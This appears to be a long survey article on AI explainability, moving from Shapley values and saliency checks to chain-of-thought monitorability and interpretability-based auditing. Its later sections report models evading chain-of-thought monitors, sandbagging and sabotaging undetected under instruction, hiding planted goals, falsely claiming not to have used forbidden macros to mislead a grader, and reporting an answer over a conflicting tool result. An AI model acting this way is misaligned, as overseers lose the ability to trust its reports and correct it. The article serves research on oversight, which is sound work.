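φ_i = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So a Shapley value is the average amount that an input adds, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

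Suppose the output is 0 with no inputs, 10 with only A, 20 with only B, and 50 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The two shares add up to the full 50. The inputs contribute 10 and 20 on their own, and another 20 appears only when both are present. The method splits that 20 equally, which is a reasonable rule for sharing money but doesn't show how the network combines A and B.

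With 20 inputs there are over a million groups, so tools such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, usually estimate the values. A network also can't run with an input missing, so somebody has to decide how to simulate its absence. SHAP typically fills in values from other records. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this decision among five that distinguish attribution methods.

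For the refused applicant, suppose "absent" means "off". Each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of 0. The lender would tell the applicant that neither input made any difference, although switching off either one alone would have led to approval.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

Saliency maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the map each time. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely.

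| Method | What it computes | Did the map change? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Yes |
| GradCAM | The same for the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Yes |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient with negative values removed at each ReLU on the way back | No |
| Guided GradCAM | The previous two multiplied together | No |

The maps from Guided BackProp looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any training. In a photograph of a bird, those outlines trace the bird, so a viewer would easily conclude that the network had used the right part of the image.

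In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape had led the network to its answer.

Some methods fell in between. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so a black pixel, whose value is 0, always gets 0. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up in the map even if the network has learned nothing. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but a person could still make out the shape.

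*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized these tests, arguing that the outcome depends on the pictures. It used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. So the method does respond to the network when a picture contains more than one object that could determine the label, but its map of an ordinary photograph with one obvious object is still poor evidence of how the network reached its decision.

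Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a network designed to show how each patch of a picture affects the result, and found that HiT's maps changed greatly when the weights did. This is the least one should expect, since a map that changed at random whenever the weights changed would also pass.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

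Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output or the output for a black picture.
- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

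Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Even when a model has only one input, an attribution can fail to show how a small change in that input would affect the output. Suppose a model scores applicants only on income, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 for a particular applicant. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these outputs, so income's attribution is 0.4. It would be 0.4 whether earning a little more would raise the applicant's score or lower it.

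With many inputs, the same thing can happen to each of them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the applicant, and any attribution value one cares to name, a sufficiently flexible network exists that has both. Suppose somebody uses only the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the score. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when that is correct, both for the least favourable network. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

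The theorem covers every possible network, and explanations might be more reliable for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the input mattered locally. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but the experiment treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people want to know the effect of a single pixel.

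Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar approach for credit scores.

The 2026 survey similarly holds that when two methods disagree, which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. That is a good reason not to treat an attribution as *the* explanation. But whether a higher income would have changed the decision has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's axioms.

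Another theorem concerns rankings of inputs. Suppose income and spending rise and fall together in the training data. Two networks can then be equally accurate even though one relies more on income and the other more on spending. A faithful ranking must put income first for one network and spending first for the other. A stable ranking gives the same order for both, and a complete one (in a different sense from before) ranks every pair of inputs. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint from May, proves a result of this kind in four lines and includes a computer-checked version.

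A lender with one fixed network can still faithfully rank the reasons for a decision. But if it retrains the network every month, two applicants with identical records may receive different reasons, even though the lender's decisions have hardly changed.

### Fooling the auditor

An organisation that wants to hide discrimination can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP run a network on artificial records. These records mix values from different people, which produces combinations that no real person has, such as an age of 20 with 30 years of work experience.

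In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that could distinguish real records from the artificial ones these tools use to test a model. One classifier judged real defendants by race but judged the artificial records by an irrelevant factor, so LIME's explanations pointed to that factor. The scheme works like a backdoor in reverse, because the classifier misbehaves on ordinary inputs and behaves well when an auditor tests it.

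Auditors have several defences. They can generate test records in which the inputs vary together as they do in real data, so that a classifier can't easily tell them from real records. They can check that the model they are examining gives the same answers as the one in use. With access to the code and weights, they can look for a part that exists only to recognise artificial records. In this case, they could also have exposed the classifier much more simply with a table of its real decisions broken down by race, which doesn't require explaining any of them.

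### What an honest explanation gives away

An accurate explanation can reveal more about a model than the model's owner intended. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli and colleagues showed that an outsider who receives gradients as explanations can copy a model with far fewer queries than one who sees only its outputs. In the simplest case, a linear model with 1,000 inputs, someone who sees only the scores needs 1,001 of them to work out the weights and the bias. Someone who also sees the gradient needs only one score, because the gradient is the list of weights.

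Explanations can also expose private information about people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations can help an attacker tell whether a model's training data included a particular person's record. If all the records came from patients with one disease, that would reveal the person's diagnosis. A method that explains a decision by showing similar training cases discloses those cases directly.

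A model's owners can limit the number of queries, round the numbers, or give only the main reasons. They can also add noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Most of these defences remove detail, so they can leave people with little to check. For example, the short list of reasons that an American lender sends to an applicant leaks very little, but the applicant can't check much with it. Showing the full explanation only to a court or regulator, as European law allows for trade secrets, avoids much of this conflict.

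### Rudin's argument for readable models

Following Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models for high-stakes decisions would avoid these problems. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that readable models are no less accurate than unreadable ones for many loan decisions, criminal risk predictions and healthcare problems.

Her argument is about how many good models a dataset allows. The Rashomon set, which takes its name from a Japanese film, contains every model that does almost as well as the best one:

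error of the model ≤ smallest possible error + ε

where ε is a small allowance. Rudin reasons as follows:

1. Whether a person repays a loan or commits a crime depends on much that is missing from the data. From the model's point of view, the outcomes are noisy.
2. Noise makes it difficult to tell good models apart, so the Rashomon set is large.
3. A large set of very different models is likely to include some simple ones.
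4. So a lender or a court can choose a simple model and lose little or no accuracy.

If a model is right on 70% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by almost three percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish the model from one that is right 71% of the time. Rudin says that she and her collaborators have since proved, under very general conditions, that noise lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

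Caruana and colleagues found that a readable model fitted to pneumonia data was about as accurate as the best unreadable models they tried. This model was more flexible than logistic regression, which the neural network clearly beat in the pneumonia project described earlier. It has a curve for each factor and a small chart for some pairs of factors. Doctors could see from it that asthma appeared to lower the risk, and could remove that part of the model.

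As Rudin points out in Scallan's interview, a variable that is important to one good model may be unimportant to another, so its importance in a single model is weak evidence about the world. She proposes examining the whole set of good models to find the variables that matter to all of them. This would help a scientist studying why people default, but not a refused applicant, who needs to know about the one model that made the decision.

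Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables, as one would expect, because a simple model can match a complex one when the data is noisy. Photographs have less of this noise, since a photograph of a dog contains nearly everything needed to recognise the dog. Text is harder to predict, but the errors of language models have kept falling as the models have grown, which suggests that the data supports the extra complexity. Researchers have built image networks that are partly readable by design, such as HiT, but nobody has built a readable model that writes and programs like a frontier language model. Following Rudin's advice would therefore mean not using frontier language models for high-stakes decisions. That may be the right choice for a court, but it doesn't help with the models that people already use for other things.

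### How often a model mentions what influenced it

Many language models offer an explanation in words, writing a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike a saliency map, this text can be part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model takes it as input. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that training favours reasoning that helps the model get the right answer, and that OpenAI doesn't penalise the model for what it writes in its chain of thought.

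Researchers usually test the chain of thought by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

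Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, which changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training mattered more than its size.

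The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to a user's opinion only about half the time, which is worrying because models commonly tell users what they want to hear. The final answers that users see were also much less informative than the reasoning. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers are shorter, and a keyword doesn't prove that the model admitted being influenced, but a user who reads only the answer learns less.

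Even the headline percentages are uncertain, because they depend on how the cases are classified. Young notes that three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

### Is leaving something out the same as lying?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain of thought may omit a hint and still describe real steps in the model's reasoning. Any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. In their view, the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

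The researchers tested three small models, and the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same texts. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had affected it. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

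Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models repeated attempts. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the earlier omissions were due to lack of space. But if the chance of mentioning the hint were the same for every question, a model that mentioned it in only 13% of attempts would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. That model would leave the hint out of 87% of its chains of thought, and an auditor usually has just one to read. For two other kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

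Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the text is false, and they don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. But an explanation that describes several real steps and omits the decisive one still doesn't give a refused applicant what they needed.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Developers increasingly ask for monitorability, a weaker property than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to predict something of interest, such as whether the model is cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. The text is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the working. Monitoring fails if the text omits important information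 or expresses it in a form the monitor can't understand.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Early results were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI reported on 13 evaluations and found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable". Reading the chain of thought worked far better than watching only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often replace a larger one with only a small loss of ability, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards, had not noticeably reduced monitorability.

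### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) reports is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

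In March, OpenAI tested how well models could control their reasoning by instructing them to change how they wrote it, and the models struggled to comply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases for chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought, so the monitor had no reasoning to read.

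OpenAI cautions that most of these results come from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring, and a model that can hide its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the chain of thought has become less informative, so if the monitor that raises the flags relies on it, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

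Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety researchers were also worried about this architecture, though less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

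Later research suggests that Astra is part of a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it controls the one it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase a model's control over the chain it writes. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor. In December 2026, the UK institute AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that its own tests of unreleased models showed a weakening of several properties that make monitoring possible.

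Outsiders can't easily follow the trend across companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of faithfulness but measure and report it differently, while Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety framework reports. OpenAI has concluded from Astra's results that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations.

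## What can explanations of a network's mechanism detect?

Activations are long lists of numbers, so anyone who monitors or audits a model by reading them needs a tool to make them usable. Researchers have four main kinds of tool. All of them require white-box access to the network's weights and activations, whereas black-box testing uses only the network's outputs.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
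|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | A probability, for instance that a request is harmful | New labelled examples |
| Lens | Activations from one layer | A ranked list of words | Changing the activations that stand for a word |
| Attribution graph | A model and one prompt | A diagram of the features that led to the answer | Removing or swapping features |
| Activation describer | Activations at one token | A description in ordinary language | Rebuilding the activations from the description |

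### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so a probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. It can also find information that has no effect on the network's behaviour. In the three-unit network from the first section, h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so a probe on h2 detects "both on" perfectly. If we change the output from h1 − 2·h2 to h1 alone, the probe works as well as before, even though h2 no longer affects the output.

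Raising h2 by 1 reveals the difference, because it lowers the original network's output by 2 and leaves the altered network's output unchanged. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They warn readers to consider carefully what the mere presence of information can prove.

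### Turning activations into words

A language model ends by multiplying its last layer's activations by a matrix, W_U, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activations to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The method assumes every layer uses the same coordinates.

Suppose each layer has two activations, and in the last layer the first is the score for "Austin" and the second is the score for "Texas". An earlier layer has the activations (1, 0), and the layers after it swap the two numbers. The logit lens translates (1, 0) as "Austin", but these activations make the model more likely to output "Texas".

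In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It corrects for such changes by measuring how a small change in a layer's activations affects the last layer:

J = average of ∂(last layer at token t′) / ∂(this layer at token t)

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

Here h is the list of activations, norm rescales it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The average covers a thousand prompts and every t′ from t onwards, so the lens captures what the activations make the model likely to say, both immediately and later. In the swap example, J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens correctly gives "Texas".

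When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens detected "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers can test whether such words matter by swapping the activations for two words and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. When they suppressed everything the lens can detect, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so the lens seems to detect something the model needs for reasoning.

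The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, although the paper describes extensions to phrases. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which is useful because most of the evidence comes from the company that built the lens and the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

A lens shows what a model represents at one point, and an attribution graph shows how such representations combine to produce an answer. When both inputs to the small network are on, h1 is 2 and adds 2 to the output, while h2 is 1 and subtracts 2. A diagram with those numbers on its arrows shows why the output is 0.

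A diagram of every neuron in a language model would be far too large to read, so researchers usually replace the neurons with an approximation built from features similar to those in a sparse autoencoder. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later ones and keep only the strongest links.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the graph suggested that it had worked this out in steps:

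1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital.
3. These features and the ones for Texas together activated features that favoured "Austin".

The graph also contained a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model may partly have remembered that the two go together.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would have made little difference. Damage to the network can't explain the result either, because a damaged model could have given any wrong answer, but this one gave California's capital.

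Anyone can now try this on an open model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, shows how to change a model's answer for the capital of Texas to Sacramento by strengthening a California feature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the same kind of question in ordinary neurons, and could also change the answer by intervening on it. This makes it less likely that the step through Texas is an artefact of the features researchers chose.

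Users of Neuronpedia choose the feature, position and strength of the intervention. Adjusting these until the answer changes gives weaker evidence than fixing them beforehand. The Dallas example is also unusually clear. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers just one prompt.

### Training a model to describe activations

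Reading a graph takes an expert a lot of time, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations it is given, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on questions with known answers and hope it will also be right when the answer is unknown.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no such answers. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns activations into a text of a few hundred tokens. The other, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training reduces

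loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the list of activations, V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. The finished pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information, but not that its ordinary meaning is true, because the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the team paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

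A more serious problem is that the verbaliser often invented details, such as a quotation that was not in the model's input. Its texts became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no such record for claims about the model's reasoning. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for those claims.

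Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of those claims by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already picked its rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

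This could have happened because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The team asked the model for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text made odd answers much more common, while a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit didn't tell the model to write an odd number, so it probably altered something the model used to choose its answer.

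### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple probes?

A tool that produces convincing explanations can still be less useful than a simpler one. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on the features of sparse autoencoders were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompts the probes had not seen in training. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

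That result is not very surprising, because an ordinary probe can use everything in the activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder has already discarded some of it. The task also had labelled examples, which suit a probe. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help when nobody knows what to look for, and the result is weak evidence about that use. But many practical tasks do have labels, and for those a developer should start with a probe.

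The evidence has become more mixed for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple methods on the AxBench benchmark, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines. The result may depend on which features researchers pick. Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, such as several that all seemed to be about the same colour. On a given prompt, only one feature in each group changed the answer. A researcher who chose at random from the descriptions would pick the wrong feature most of the time, and could easily conclude that the whole method had failed.

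A more worrying result comes from sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. In many settings, their features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Some saliency maps failed the same kind of test, as the previous section described. A trained model's features may still be meaningful, but a high score of this kind is poor evidence that they are.

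Arora and colleagues also found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, researchers could often skip training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap's second paper, from November 2026, applies neurons to detection, steering and auditing, the main jobs people had built dictionaries for.

### Three teams out of four

An auditing game tests whether a tool helps when the auditors don't know what is wrong. One team plants a flaw in a model and trains the model to hide it, and then other teams try to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known auditing game.

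The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these preferences and conceal why. To win, a team had to discover that the model was trying to please reward models, not just that it favored chocolate in recipes.

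Three of the four teams won, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and lost. This is limited evidence for the value of white-box access, because the winners' advantage could have come from the data. With only one losing team, skill or luck may also have played a part.

Black-box methods did find some evidence. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original model revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. At the 11.4% rate, 20 samples would contain at least one hint about 91% of the time, though an auditor would still have to recognise it.

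Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar model from Llama 3.3 and trained it not to reveal its goal in conversations designed to expose it. After this training, both methods almost always failed, even though the training had not included either. A sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model had a feature that activated when the altered model acted on its odd preferences. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers weren't sure it would have helped a team find the hidden goal.

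### Automatic auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore had an AI agent play it many times. The agent won 13% of the time on its own, and 42% of the time when another program combined the findings of many runs. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so repetition and recognising a good answer could explain much of the improvement. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results.

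In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the game to test the verbaliser. Without access to the training data, an auditor won 12 to 15% of the time with the verbaliser and less than 3% without it, even using other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

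This is the clearest success for a white-box tool in an auditing game, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the invented documents. Its descriptions may have come partly from those weights instead of the activations it was given. That may not matter to an auditor looking for the flaw, but it matters to anyone who treats such texts as a record of a model's thoughts.

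Agents with access to the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately with an ordinary search for "reward model". The verbaliser added nothing when agents had this access. A developer should therefore search its own training data before trying anything more elaborate. But outside auditors often can't search that data, and some flaws may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

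### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing tools on only one planted flaw gives a narrow basis for comparing them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

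| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many different prompts and collected the results. Without the helper, these methods did no better than conversation alone, mostly because the agent used them too little or badly. Adjusting activations towards honesty, a white-box method, made the agent much less successful. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

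The white-box tools' results depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They taught half the models a behaviour through documents describing it and the other half through conversations demonstrating it. They also used a weaker and a stronger form of training to teach models not to confess. The next table shows the average change in the agent's success rate when it got one of five white-box tools.

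| Behaviour taught through | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. A real model with a hidden behaviour might resemble these or be even harder. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, and flaws that arise in ordinary training could be more spread out.

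White-box tools sometimes helped the agent find what conversation missed. In one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which had shown it features about regulation and AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, probably because most of these tools read activations from 50 general prompts. If none of the prompts comes from an Anthropic researcher, those activations may show no sign of the behaviour. Having a model write the user's next message worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

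Sheshadri and colleagues also found that evidence alone was often not enough. In models that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. A stronger agent or a human expert might have done better, so the benchmark may underestimate how much the tools can help.

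The test may also make auditing look easier than it is. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make ten guesses, so it could guess wrong without penalty. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often the agent reports a problem in a model that has none.

Black-box testing doesn't always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which black-box testing was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. They also cite research by Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after further training. An agent given these comparisons was significantly better at identifying what the training had been about than one that could only question the model. The method requires the earlier version of the model, so a developer can use it but a customer may not be able to.

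### What Anthropic found in its own models

Auditing games use planted flaws, so inspecting real models before release provides important additional evidence. Most of the published examples from 2026 come from Anthropic, which builds the models, inspects them and chooses what to report.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue, and replacing vodka with champagne didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in their original language, and they searched for such examples and found them.

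This is one of the best cases for internal inspection because the training data independently confirmed the explanation. An engineer might have guessed that answers in the wrong language came from mismatched training data and searched for such data, but the texts gave the researchers a specific reason to look.

In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and required it to use a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A black-box test was enough to reveal this behaviour. The verbaliser and an attribution graph both suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied more on its own result. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

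Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told during training not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The verbaliser's texts described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone reading the code could have seen that the claim was false, but these texts added evidence about the motive.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

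Internal inspection could be most valuable for checking whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Black-box testing can miss this because the model may not mention its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the verbaliser's texts described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

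Anthropic found signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in programming and 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some tests more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same. Adjusting the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test changed the figures in the expected direction.

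The percentages are easy to misread because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if the text for even one of them referred to a test. If each text had a 0.6% chance of doing so, independently of the others, this rule would flag 26% of transcripts. The much lower figure for real conversations suggests that they do differ from tests, but the model may spend little time on the idea that it is being tested. A text could also count if it mentioned the format of a particular benchmark. Recognising a familiar kind of problem isn't quite the same as suspecting a test, and it need not change how the model behaves.

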